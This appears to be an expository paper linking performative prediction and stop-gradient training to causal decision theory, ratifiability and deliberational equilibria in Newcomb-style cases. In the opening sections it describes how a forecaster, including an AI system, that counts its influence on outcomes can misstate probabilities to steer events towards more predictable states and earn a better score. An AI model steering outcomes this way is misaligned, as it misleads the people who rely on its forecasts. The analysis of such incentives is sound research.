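# Self-consistent forecasts as ratifiable choices: what stop-gradient training has in common with causal decision theory

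## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and training that ignores the effect

A performative forecast affects the event it describes. Election polls are the usual example, since voters read them. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) distinguishes a bandwagon effect, in which voters shift towards the leading party, from an underdog effect, in which they shift towards a trailing one. Researchers disagree about how strong either effect is. One survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, found that voters moved towards a party they had heard was gaining, but found no sympathy vote for a party that was losing. Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong. A prediction of the fastest route can fail because so many drivers follow it, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

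A forecaster with this kind of influence can score well either by describing the world correctly or by pushing it towards a state that is easier to describe. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, face a similar difficulty when an agent's choice is evidence about the agent's situation. A training technique called the stop-gradient connects the two subjects. It adjusts the forecaster towards the outcome without rewarding it for having changed the outcome, and a forecaster trained this way can settle only on forecasts that come true once made.

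### Can a public forecast come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the activity it was about and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the formal reply to two papers from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, worked with market prices, and Herbert Simon worked with election polls. All three concluded that at least one forecast stays correct after it is published, so long as the outcome lies within bounds and depends continuously on the forecast.

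Some notation will make the argument short. Let p be the forecast, meaning the probability that the forecaster reports for an event, say that the incumbent wins. Let f(p) be the probability that the incumbent really has of winning once the forecaster has published p. The function f is the response function. A fixed point of f, or self-consistent forecast, is a forecast that is correct once made, so that f(p) = p. (The papers of 1954 dealt with prices and vote shares, but nothing in the argument changes.)

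When there is only one probability to forecast, a graph of f is enough to prove that a self-consistent forecast exists. The horizontal axis shows the forecast p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability that results, f(p). A forecast is self-consistent where the graph meets the diagonal f(p) = p. The graph starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts over many outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used.

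Suppose that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. The incumbent is the favourite whatever the forecast, and a higher forecast helps a little. If a pollster publishes 0.6, the true probability becomes 0.72, whereas a published forecast of 0.75 is accurate because the true probability is then also 0.75.

The theorem does not guarantee a self-consistent forecast if the response jumps, because the curve can then skip over the diagonal. It also does not guarantee that there is only one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 might make 0.1 the true probability, and the same might hold for 0.8 and 0.9. Whichever of the three the system reports, it makes a decision about the founder's future for reasons that were not part of her question.

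Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never find the self-consistent forecast even where one exists. This objection is partly answered where the same kind of situation recurs, because a forecaster can then learn from what happened after its earlier forecasts, without knowing f beforehand. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives efficient procedures for doing this, which the papers of 1954 did not attempt.

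Self-consistency is also different from self-fulfilment. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that brings about its own truth. A self-consistent forecast only has to be true after publication, so even a forecast with no influence on the outcome can be self-consistent. For example, if f(p) is 0.3 whatever forecast p is published, then 0.3 is the only fixed point.

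### Scoring the forecaster

A forecaster who learns from outcomes needs a measure of success. A scoring rule assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, with higher numbers for better forecasts. Write S(p, q) for the expected score of forecast p when the event has probability q. The rule is strictly proper if, for any fixed q, the expected score is highest only for the report p = q. Under such a rule a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting exactly what it believes. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and developers train large language models on it. The quadratic score is easier to work with by hand. It is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not, so that

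S(p, q) = −(q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²).

With q held fixed, the derivative of the expected score with respect to p is 2q(1 − p) − 2(1 − q)p, which simplifies to 2(q − p). The expected score therefore rises until the forecast p equals the true probability q, then falls. With q at 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both get −0.25. The formula can be rearranged as S(p, q) = −(q − p)² − q(1 − q), where the first term penalizes the forecast's error and the second penalizes the event's uncertainty, which the forecaster ordinarily can't change.

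A performative forecaster can. For it the words "for any fixed q" in the definition of strict propriety no longer describe the situation, because q is f(p) and moves with the forecast. There are now two different things one might ask the forecaster to do:

- choose p to maximise S(p, f(p)), counting the effect of the forecast on the outcome;
- choose p to maximise S(p, q), with q held at f(p).

If the forecaster maximises S(p, f(p)), a small change in p matters twice over. It changes how well the report fits a given probability, and it changes the probability. For the quadratic score the full slope is

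2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The factor 2p − 1 appears because a more probable event helps a forecaster who has reported more than one half and hurts one who has reported less. In the polling example f′(p) is 0.2, the whole expression comes to 1 − 1.2p, and the best forecast is 5/6, about 0.833. The incumbent's chance is then only about 0.767. The forecaster overstates it by nearly seven percentage points, knows that it does, and still gets a slightly better expected score (−0.183) than the self-consistent forecast of 0.75 would earn (−0.188). It has accepted some error in return for a more predictable election.

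Maximising S(p, q) with q held at f(p) is a repeated procedure in which q is fixed during each step and updated between steps. The forecaster works out the probability that its current forecast p produces, fixes q at that value, and finds the forecast that maximises S for that q. If this differs from p, the forecaster moves p towards it and repeats the process. The objective therefore gives a direction of correction at each forecast, rather than a single curve with a highest point as S(p, f(p)) does. A forecaster that follows it can stop only where the correction is zero.

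### The stop-gradient

A modern forecasting program contains many adjustable numbers, which training adjusts. After a forecast, the training software calculates a slope for each number, which is how steeply the score would have risen or fallen if that number had been slightly higher. These slopes together form the gradient. The software then shifts every number a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process many times. To calculate a slope, it follows the arithmetic from the adjustable number to the forecast and from the forecast to the score. Where there are several routes, it adds up their contributions.

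Suppose that the software can calculate f(p), perhaps because it includes a model of the voters. The forecast p then affects the score in two ways. It does so directly, because the score compares p with the outcome, and also through the voters, because p affects f(p), which affects the score. A stop-gradient is an instruction to ignore the effect through the voters when calculating slopes. The software still uses the actual value of f(p) to compute the score, but treats it as a constant when calculating slopes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write the resulting objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where ⊥ marks the quantity to hold constant. The symbol stands for a command that the common machine-learning libraries provide. They remark that ⊥ is not really a mathematical function, since no function equals its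 input everywhere and also has slope zero everywhere.

In the formula above, the command deletes the term f′(p)(2p − 1) and leaves 2(f(p) − p), the same slope that a forecaster with no influence would face if the event had probability f(p). In the polling example, suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and each correction is a quarter of the slope. The incumbent's chance is 0.7, so the slope is 0.4 and the forecast moves to 0.6. That raises the chance to 0.72, and the next forecasts are 0.66 and 0.696, approaching 0.75, where the slope is zero. With the deleted term restored, the slope at 0.75 would be 0.1, and training would move the forecast past this accurate forecast to 0.833.

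Often no explicit stop-gradient command is needed. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a program that makes a forecast, waits for the event, and then adjusts itself by the slope of the score for the observed outcome. The program receives the outcome only as a 1 or 0, with no record of how the forecast contributed to it. Under the quadratic score, the slope is 2(1 − p) if the event happened and −2p if it did not. The event happens with probability f(p), so the average slope is 2f(p)(1 − p) − 2(1 − f(p))p, which again comes to 2(f(p) − p). This average of slopes differs from the slope of the average score, which would also account for the forecast's effect on the event's probability.

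Treutlein and Hudson caution that a program may have learned a different objective from the one its training rewards. The corrections describe what training rewards on the cases it covers, so the difference would show only on new questions. This caution applies to everything said here about training.

### Stable forecasts and fixed points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the two objectives their current names in *Performative Prediction*, which was motivated by a practical problem with retraining. A bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its records no longer match its model, so it retrains the model on the new records, and the new model changes borrowers' behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues asked where the retraining ends. They called a model performatively stable if no other model would have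 a lower loss on the data that this model brings about, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would bring about. Their example was a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the election with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p is a special case of it.

A single forecast p\* is performatively stable if it is a best reply to the outcome probability it produces, meaning that no p gives a higher value of S(p, f(p\*)) than p\* does. The performatively optimal forecast is the one with the highest S(p, f(p)). "Score-maximising forecast" is a plainer name for it, since "optimal" can suggest that the forecast is best for people other than the forecaster. "Stable" can also mislead, because it means only that p\* meets the best-reply condition, and training that has drifted a little way from p\* may or may not return there.

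Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Suppose p\* is a fixed point, so f(p\*) = p\*. For any other forecast p, the score S(p, f(p\*)) equals S(p, p\*), which is lower than S(p\*, p\*) by strict propriety. Hence p\* is the best reply to the probability it produces, so it is stable. Conversely, suppose p\* is stable and let q = f(p\*). By strict propriety, the only best reply to q is q. Since p\* is a best reply to q, p\* = q = f(p\*), so p\* is a fixed point.

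The proof works for any f, continuous or not. Continuity ensures that a fixed point exists, but the equivalence holds even without one, because then there is no stable forecast either. The proof does require that the forecaster be free to report any probability. If a bank's model is too crude to fit its borrowers, stability no longer guarantees accuracy, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe. A stable model is then only the best of the available models on the data it generates.

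An accurate forecast is not necessarily one that anyone should want. Perdomo constructs a case in which predictions pass any test of whether they match the outcomes they induce, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes and have the largest expected error of any predictor compared. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is fitting data from current conditions, from steering, which is changing the data to be more favorable. A stop-gradient removes the reward for steering, but the forecast still has its effects, good or bad.

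### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated for more than half a century, raises a similar question about whether to count a connection between one's act and the world or set it aside. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

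Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, weighing outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The choice cannot affect whether the $1,000,000 is already in the box. Whatever probability r the agent gives to its being there, taking one box has an expected value of r × $1,000,000 and taking both adds $1,000, so the causal theorist takes both.

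According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the most common objection to the causal theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality, and that someone who finds a million in the opaque box would still have done better by taking both boxes. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. The two often agree, but they can differ even in ordinary life, without a predictor. Suppose that a single underlying cause produces both a disease and a pleasant habit, and that the habit doesn't cause the disease. Indulging the habit is then bad news about one's health but doesn't harm it.

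### Which kind of reasoner?

The two forecasting objectives resemble evidential and causal decision theory. Maximising S(p, f(p)) means judging each forecast by the probability the event would have given that forecast, much as the evidential theorist judges each choice by what it would indicate about the box. Maximising S(p, q) with q held fixed means taking the state of the world as given and choosing what would be best in it, as the causal theorist does. The essay *Partial Agency* describes the same division in game theory, where a player's strategy affects the payoff causally, through the direct effects of the player's actions, and "acausally", through the other players' knowledge of the strategy. Oesterheld and colleagues take the comparison furthest, describing a causal decision theorist who believes that its score depends causally on p and only acausally on f(p). A forecast is ratifiable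 if it still looks best, causally assessed, once the agent is sure of making it. They say that such an agent can settle only on a fixed point, because no other forecast is ratifiable.

That agent's belief would be an odd one for a pollster to hold. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has finished before the agent chooses, so nothing the agent does can alter the contents of the box. But a poll comes out before people vote, and it changes how they vote. A causal decision theorist who understood this and cared only about the score would count the influence in full and report 0.833, as an evidential decision theorist would. The forecaster trained with a stop-gradient reports 0.75 because its training holds the voters' behavior constant, even though the forecast changes that behavior.

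## Death in Damascus and the psychopath button: choices that undermine themselves

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes still looks better to a causal decision theorist once she is sure that she will take them. But if the pollster in the election described above settles on a forecast of 0.5, the incumbent's chance is then 0.7, and 0.5 no longer looks like the best reply. Philosophers have discussed choices that undermine themselves in this way since 1978, mostly through two examples in which the agent has only two options.

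### Death in Damascus

The older example is a folk tale. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks startled, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had looked startled because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. The story long predates Somerset Maugham's version in the play *Sheppey*.

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 version of *Death in Damascus* adds that Death works from an appointment book whose entries are based on highly reliable predictions made weeks earlier. A person dies if and only if the book correctly names the city where they will be at the stated time. The man knows all this and knows that the book has an entry for him tomorrow.

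The man cannot change the entry now, but whichever city he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that the entry names it. Assume that survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. If he decides on Aleppo, he should be 99 per cent sure that Death will be there, so going to Aleppo has an expected value of 0.01 and staying in Damascus has 0.99. He therefore decides to stay. But now he should be 99 per cent sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying has an expected value of 0.01 and going to Aleppo has 0.99.

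It may seem odd that a causal decision theorist should have this trouble, since the causal theory sets aside what an act merely indicates. The evidence gets in by another route. To work out what a journey to Aleppo would cause, the man needs a probability for each possible entry in the book, and he uses whatever probability he has at that moment. Deciding on a city changes that probability. The entry stays as it was, and only his estimate of what each journey would bring about has moved. (A published poll does change the voters, but the calculation has the same form, because the probability that the agent should use depends on the option that the agent has settled on.)

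### The psychopath button

Damascus and Aleppo are equally good apart from the risk of meeting Death, so it is hard to have a strong opinion about which the man should choose. Andy Egan's 2007 example is asymmetric. Paul has a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live with psychopaths than die, and he is confident that hardly anyone but a psychopath would press such a button. Pressing it would not make him a psychopath, but it would be evidence that he already was one.

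*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) assigns numbers to the case. Pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, while refraining is worth 0 either way. The probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses. Suppose it is 0.02 given that he refrains.

If Paul is almost certain at first that he won't press the button, he puts his chance of being a psychopath at about 0.02. The causal value of pressing is then 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8. Not pressing is worth 0, so he decides to press. Once he is sure that he will press, he puts that chance at 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100, or −89.

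Egan offered this as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Most people who hear the story think Paul would be a fool to press, but a causal theorist who consults only his initial beliefs will press. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, shares Egan's judgment, although he also thinks causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of decision was evidential, proposed a test that bears on such cases. Skyrms (1990) reports in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that one should not always choose the act that would be the best news. He wanted to accommodate these examples without bringing causation into the theory. His maxim was to choose for the person one expects to be after choosing.

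Write des(B | A is chosen) for the desirability of performing B given that one has chosen A. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* states the condition in these terms. An act A is unratifiable if, for some alternative B,

des(A | A is chosen) < des(B | A is chosen).

Otherwise A is ratifiable. The agent first strikes out every unratifiable act and then maximises expected utility among those that remain.

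The notation separates choosing an act from performing it. People sometimes choose one thing and do another, because a hand slips or their nerve fails, so we can ask how good it would be to take one box after choosing both. Jeffrey assumed that once an agent knows what she has chosen, her act gives no further evidence about the state of the world. On that assumption, taking one box after choosing both would be no sign that the million was there, and would lose her $1,000. So only taking both boxes is ratifiable.

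The causal form of the condition does not need the assumption. Let K range over the states of the world that the act cannot affect, and let u(B, K) be the value of performing B in state K. For someone who is sure of choosing A, the causal value of B is

V(B | A) = Σ P(K | A is chosen) × u(B, K),

where the sum runs over all the states. A is ratifiable if V(A | A) is at least as great as V(B | A) for every alternative B. To apply this to a forecaster, put forecasts in place of acts and the score in place of u, and treat the event as something that the forecast cannot affect. The causal value of reporting p′, for a forecaster sure of reporting p, is then S(p′, f(p)). A ratifiable forecast is one that no p′ improves on, which is the definition of a performatively stable forecast.

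Jeffrey's original condition and the causal condition can give different results. Suppose Death's book accounts for any last-minute change of plan. A man who has chosen Aleppo but then stays in Damascus should expect to meet Death in Damascus, so staying would be no better than going. Both cities are therefore ratifiable under Jeffrey's condition. Neither is ratifiable under the causal condition, because a man who is sure he will go to Aleppo assigns probability 0.99 to Death being there and uses that probability to evaluate both cities, which makes Damascus look better.

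For the button, the causal values are as follows.

| Paul is sure that he will | Chance that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | 0.9 | −89 | 0 |
| refrain | 0.02 | 7.8 | 0 |

Whichever act Paul is sure he will choose, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable. Wedgwood takes this as a reason to drop the requirement that rational choices be ratifiable, since it would leave Paul with no rational choice. Wedgwood thinks Paul plainly has one, which is not to press the button.

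### Deliberation as a gradual process

In the table, Paul goes from no decision to complete certainty in one step. In Brian Skyrms's 1990 work on rational deliberation, the agent moves gradually. Arntzenius describes his own theory as little more than an exposition of Skyrms.

Paul begins with some credence, or degree of belief, that he will press. He uses it to work out how likely he is to be a psychopath, and then calculates the causal value of each act. He compares these values with the value of the status quo, his present state of indecision, which Skyrms takes to be the average of the acts' values weighted by the agent's credence in performing each. Paul then raises his credence in an act that beats the status quo, without becoming certain of it. He updates his belief about being a psychopath to match and repeats the calculation.

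Arntzenius puts two conditions on the way a causal deliberator's credences change:

- the deliberator raises the credence of an act only if its causal value is greater than that of the status quo;
- the deliberator raises the total credence of all the acts whose causal value is greater than that of the status quo.

Under the first condition, the agent never raises its credence in an act that is worse than the status quo. Under the second, its credences must keep changing while some act is better than the status quo. A deliberational equilibrium is a state in which no act is better than the status quo, so further deliberation doesn't change the agent's credences.

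Let x be Paul's credence that he will press. His credence c that he is a psychopath is then

c = 0.9x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.02 + 0.88x,

and the causal value of pressing is 10(1 − c) − 100c, or 10 − 110c. Refraining is worth 0. If pressing has a positive value it beats the status quo, and x has to rise. If its value is negative, refraining beats the status quo, and x has to fall. The two acts are equally good when c is 1/11, about 0.091, which makes x equal to (1/11 − 0.02)/0.88, or about 0.081.

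Suppose that Paul starts at x = 0.5 and that in each round he adds 1/200 of the current value of pressing to x. That value is −40.6 at first, so x drops to 0.297. It then falls to 0.192, 0.138 and 0.110 on its way to the equilibrium at 0.081. If he starts near zero, he climbs to the same point. But whether he reaches it depends on the size of the steps, which Arntzenius's two conditions leave open. With steps of 1/40 of the value, Paul goes from 0.1 to 0.053, then to 0.120, then to 0.025. His swings get wider, so he doesn't settle at the equilibrium, which is still 0.081.

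In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is a credence of one half in going to each city. Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of acts and states are finite and the updating rule is continuous. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as did the 1954 papers on public predictions.

Paul's procedure also resembles stop-gradient training, with his credence that he is a psychopath playing the role of f(p). He holds this credence fixed while he compares the two acts and revises it only between rounds. An evidential theorist in Paul's position would always evaluate pressing using the 0.9 probability that she is a psychopath given that she presses. Pressing then has an expected value of −89, so she would refrain without going back and forth.

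A forecaster may report any number between 0 and 1, so it can settle on 0.75 and publish it. But Paul can only press the button or refrain, so he cannot choose 0.081 as his action.

### What a mixed decision might be

Game theorists speak of mixed decisions, in which a player performs each act with a certain probability. It is natural to picture the player using a chance device. Paul would set a dial to 8 per cent, and the device would press the button with that probability. Arntzenius rejects this picture because people hardly ever have such a device, in their brains or elsewhere, and because someone who did have one would face a different problem, with infinitely many options, one for each setting of the dial.

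Arntzenius tentatively identifies a mixed decision with the credences an agent has about their own acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory then becomes a way to assess those credences, and no longer a way to choose an act. He admits that this is odd, but accepts it because it removes the instability and lets him derive standard game theory, under certain conditions, from his theory of individual decision.

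Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects to the averaging by which Skyrms and Arntzenius value the status quo. He illustrates the mistake with a bet about pets. An animal shelter tosses a coin and sends either two cats or two dogs, called Tom and Tim. An even $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is an even $100 bet that he is a dog. Suppose the new owner has to bet that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. The expected values of the two fair bets average to zero, but the owner is certain to lose $100, because Tim is always the same species as Tom, so the fact that determines the bet also makes it lose.

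Paul's mixture has the same fault. At equilibrium his credence that he is a psychopath who will press is 0.9 × 0.081, or about 0.073, and his credence that he is a harmless man who will press is about 0.008. Carrying out the mixture therefore has an expected value of about −7.2, although each act, assessed separately, is worth 0. A man who was sure of the mixture would prefer to do either act for certain, so the mixture is not ratifiable. Plommer, using slightly different probabilities, gets a value of about −4.3 and draws the same conclusion.

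How far the objection applies depends on what the predictor can foresee. In one of Plommer's examples, a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicted the contestant would not open, and box A carries a $10 bonus either way. Her deliberation settles at a credence of 11/20 in opening A, where each box has a causal value of $55. If the host can foresee which box she will open, she is sure to miss the $100, and opening A with probability 11/20 is worth only 11/20 of the bonus, or $5.50. If he can foresee only her probabilities, and places the money at random with matching probabilities, the same mixture is worth $55 and is ratifiable. Similarly, a man who could toss a coin that Death was unable to foresee would have an even chance of living, though Plommer remarks that this would defeat the point of the story.

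The case describes pressing as evidence that Paul is a psychopath, so it would contradict the case to reply on Arntzenius's behalf that the outcome of a random process can hardly correlate with Paul's mental health. Pressing as a result of that process would then be no evidence that he was a psychopath. Arntzenius has a better reply in his own account of mixed decisions. If 0.081 is only a credence, Paul never has to choose it over pressing or refraining, and the average only shows when the two acts are equally good. This defends the equilibrium as a reasonable state of belief, but it does not give Paul an option that he will not regret.

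### Whether one may choose what one will regret

Regret matters to Arntzenius because he thinks a rational person cannot foresee regretting her own decisions. He names this principle after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. To support it, he imagines that a person has a friend who shares her values and initial beliefs, then learns more but is only allowed to give advice. Surely she should follow that advice, and her future self is in the friend's position if the only difference is that her future self has more information.

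He first uses this to argue against evidential decision theory. In his small version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds $10 or nothing, box B holds $1, and the predictor is right nine times in ten. Mary, an evidential theorist, values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2. She types in her choice of A, then sees the contents before anyone acts on her instruction. Whether A is empty or holds $10, she will wish she had asked for both, since that would have brought her a dollar more, and she can foresee this as she types. A causal theorist takes both boxes and has no such regret.

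In the psychopath button case, though, the causal theorist is the one who can foresee regret, whichever act he decides on. Plommer points out that this is a separate complaint from the one against Mary. Averaged over the decisions he might make, Paul's later estimate of the value of pressing equals his present one, so he can't expect his better-informed future self to disagree with him on balance. But each decision, once made, gives him reason to prefer the other act. A mixed decision only postpones the problem, because Paul eventually has to press or refrain, and if he finds himself pressing, he will think it very likely that he is about to die. Plommer considers this a serious objection and thinks Arntzenius has no adequate answer to it.

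The philosopher James Joyce keeps the process of deliberation but gives a different reason for it, in a 2012 proposal that Plommer tentatively defends. Making up one's mind provides evidence about what one's acts would cause, and a rational agent does not act on a calculation that leaves out such freely available evidence. Paul's first estimate of 7.8 leaves it out. He has used all of it only at the equilibrium, where the two acts are equally good, so he may pick either. He may well regret his pick a moment later because of what picking it taught him. Joyce does not count that against the choice, because Paul did not have that evidence when he made it.

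Paul knows from the start that if he picks pressing, he will come to think it a disaster. Arntzenius counts this against pressing. Joyce disagrees, because this is a fact about what Paul would believe in certain circumstances, and until they arise it gives him no evidence about whether he is a psychopath. Joyce's position seems more stable, since a decision-maker with only two acts cannot meet Arntzenius's standard by performing either. But it permits Paul to pick either act, including pressing the button, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition will think he should not be permitted to press.

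A self-consistent forecast satisfies both philosophers. If a pollster publishes 0.75 and 0.75 is then correct, the pollster has used all the evidence that the decision provides and has nothing to regret, at least when judging the forecast with the voters' response held fixed.

### The cost of stable advice

Some philosophers would rather change the theory than accept advice that shifts during deliberation. Wedgwood proposes to judge an act by how it compares with its alternatives within each state of the world, and to weight these comparisons by the probability of each state given that act. With two options, the comparison can be the difference between their values. If Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worse than refraining by 100, and if he is not, it is better by 10. The weighted comparison for pressing is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10, or −89. For refraining it is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (−10),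 or −7.8, so Paul should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either state, so the proposal recommends it whatever the probabilities. These are the two verdicts that Wedgwood set out to reconcile, and the proposal reaches them without using Paul's estimate of how likely he is to press.

Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, proves that no plausible decision theory can both satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's sure thing principle and give advice that stays the same as the agent's opinion about her own choice changes. Roughly, the principle says that if you would prefer one option to another on learning that some event had happened, and also on learning that it had not, then you should prefer that option without knowing which. Mary's case shows how a stable theory can violate this principle. Her evidential reasoning favors taking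 box A alone, however likely she thinks she is to do so. Yet she would prefer both boxes if she knew that A was empty, and also if she knew that it was full. Gallow, who counts himself among those looking for a stable theory, concludes that they will have to do without Savage's principle.

Others defend causal decision theory as it stands. Arif Ahmed's *Smokers and psychos* argues that Egan's cases are not counterexamples, because if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about them. This challenges Wedgwood, who accepts the causal verdict in Newcomb's problem but rejects it in Egan's cases. Armendt (2019), in *Causal decision theory and decision instability*, prefers unmodified causal decision theory to Arntzenius's and Joyce's versions, but finds that all three make similar recommendations in practice.

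Deliberation might also change the connection between act and state. The calculation for Paul assumed that pressing goes with a 0.9 chance of being a psychopath however long he thinks about it. Using models of deliberation in Newcomb's problem, Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, for some rational ways of deliberating, agents who examine their own beliefs and desires can break the correlation between what they do and the state of the world. For such agents the act is no longer evidence about the state, and the evidential theorist has the same reason as the causal theorist to take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, instead treat problems like Death's appointment as grounds for rejecting both theories. They propose a third, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would follow from each possible output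 of the procedure that produces her choice. An accurate prediction of that procedure would vary with its output, so the man who considers going to Aleppo cannot assume that Death would still be waiting in Damascus.

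## Wondering whether one is arrogant: a forecast that counts as evidence against itself

Paul could only press the button or leave it alone, so he had no way to act on a credence of 0.081. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a similar problem for Dave, who is wondering whether he is arrogant and can choose any credence between 0 and 1. He regards a low credence in one's own arrogance as a sign of arrogance, and a high one as a sign of modesty. His credence that he is arrogant, conditional on ending up with credence x in his own arrogance, is 1 − x for every x.

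Dave's credence doesn't affect his character. He was already arrogant or modest before he began to wonder, and the credence he settles on is only evidence of which he is.

Greaves's subject, epistemic decision theory, applies the theory of choice to beliefs. The options are the credences a person might have, and they are valued only for their accuracy, which a strictly proper scoring rule can measure. Dave is then a forecaster with the response function f(x) = 1 − x, where f(x) here means the probability he should give to being arrogant once he knows that his credence is x. That probability equals his credence only when x = 1/2.

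Dave's credence that he is arrogant is evidence about his character but does not affect it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a causal model of how a forecast affects the outcome, and counts a forecast as correct if it equals the probabilities that would result from setting the forecast at that value. If a hypnotist set Dave's credence at 0.3, his character would stay the same, and so would the probability that he was arrogant, so his curve would be flat under that definition. The line 1 − x describes what Dave should conclude from finding that he has credence x when nobody has interfered with it.

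### Why 0.3 leads to 0.7

Suppose that Dave's credence that he is arrogant is 0.3 when he starts to consider which credence to have. A causal theorist holds the probability of arrogance at 0.3 while comparing the options, so 0.3 has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule, and Dave settles on it. But once he knows that he has settled on 0.3, the probability that he is arrogant becomes 0.7. At that probability, a credence of 0.3 has an expected quadratic score of −0.37 and a credence of 0.7 has −0.21, so he changes to 0.7. Once he knows that he has changed, the probability becomes 0.3 and the two scores swap. He has the same problem as the man who cannot decide between Damascus and Aleppo.

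Strict propriety is supposed to guarantee that someone with credence 0.3 rates 0.3 above every alternative, so it is puzzling that Dave can have credence 0.3 and prefer 0.7. Konek and Levinstein (2017) deal with this puzzle in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* when they discuss another of Greaves's examples. Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x, and she can't act well enough to fake a lower credence than she has.

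If Alice has credence 0.3 and uses it to estimate accuracy, she will find that 0.3 is best. But she also knows that her chance is 0.7, and Konek and Levinstein hold that she should use the chance she knows about when it differs from her credence. She should therefore prefer 0.7 to 0.3, and anyone in her position with a credence x other than 1/2 should prefer 1 − x. Dave has no such chance to defer to, since his character is already settled, but he can use his conditional credence instead. If he stays at 0.3 after noticing that his credence is 0.3, he is ignoring something he knows.

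### The only equilibrium

Greaves proves that if Dave deliberates gradually, in the way that Skyrms and Arntzenius describe, the only place where he can stop is a credence of 1/2. The proof needs a distinction between the credence that Dave will end up with and the probability that he calculates with in the meantime. While he deliberates he is unsure where he will end up. Let m(x) be the probability he gives to ending with credence x. His present probability that he is arrogant is then

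q = Σ m(x)(1 − x),

which is 1 minus the average of the credences he might end with, weighted by m.

The causal value of ending with credence y is S(y, q), because Dave cannot affect whether he is arrogant and q is his current estimate. By strict propriety, S(y, q) is highest only when y = q. The value of the status quo is the average of S(x, q), again weighted by m. If m gives any probability to a credence other than q, this average is below S(q, q). Ending with q then beats the status quo, so deliberation must continue.

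So at an equilibrium Dave must be certain that he will end with q. His expected final credence is then q, so q = 1 − q, and q is 1/2. Conversely, 1/2 is an equilibrium, because if Dave is certain that he will end with 1/2, he gives arrogance a probability of 1/2, and no credence then has a higher causal value than 1/2.

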